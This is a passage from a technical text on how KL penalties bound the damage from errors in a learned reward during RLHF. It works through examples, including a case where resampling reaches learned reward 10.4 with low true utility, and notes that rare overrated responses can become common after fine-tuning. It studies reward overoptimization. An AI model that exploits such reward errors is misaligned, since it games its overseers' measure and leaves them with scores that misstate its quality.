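An example from Kwa and colleagues shows a more interesting case. Utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Consider a policy that resamples from the original model until the learned reward exceeds 10. It accepts about one response in 2.3 million, so its KL divergence is 14.65. Its average learned reward is 10.4 and its average utility is 0.57, while the formula for normal errors guarantees −0.4. The bound is quite close to the truth, but all it establishes is that the learned reward of 10.4 is no evidence of a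 good policy. (Kwa and colleagues say that utility approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It approaches 1, because responses with utility near 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

A penalty on the policy alone doesn't protect against transition errors, as Derman and colleagues stress. In the three-state example with $\tau=0.5$, the KL-penalized policy was guaranteed a return of at least 2.73 under reward errors. If the probability $p$ is 0.65 instead of 0.8, its return falls to 2.72, below that guarantee, even though the rewards are correct. A language model faces no transition errors within a single response, because the next state is the text so far. Once it uses tools or talks to people, the next state also depends on them.

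The theorems convert a set into a penalty, but they don't determine how large the set should be. Since $\varepsilon$ has no effect on which policy is best, training cannot reveal the right value. Changing $\tau$ does affect the policy, but in practice designers usually tune it for performance. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) treats the penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier and updates it during training. This replaces a hand-picked weight with a constraint that someone still has to choose. The paper studies disturbances to the agent's observations, not its rewards.

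The size $\varepsilon$ has to come from information about the errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists when it is safe to optimize a learned reward among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF. One could sample responses from the original model, compare the learned reward with careful human ratings, and estimate $\varepsilon$ from the average of $e^{X/\tau}$. But that average can depend almost entirely on rare, badly overrated responses. If the original model produces such a response once in 100,000 samples, a test of 10,000 samples will miss it about nine times out of ten, and fine-tuning may then make it common.
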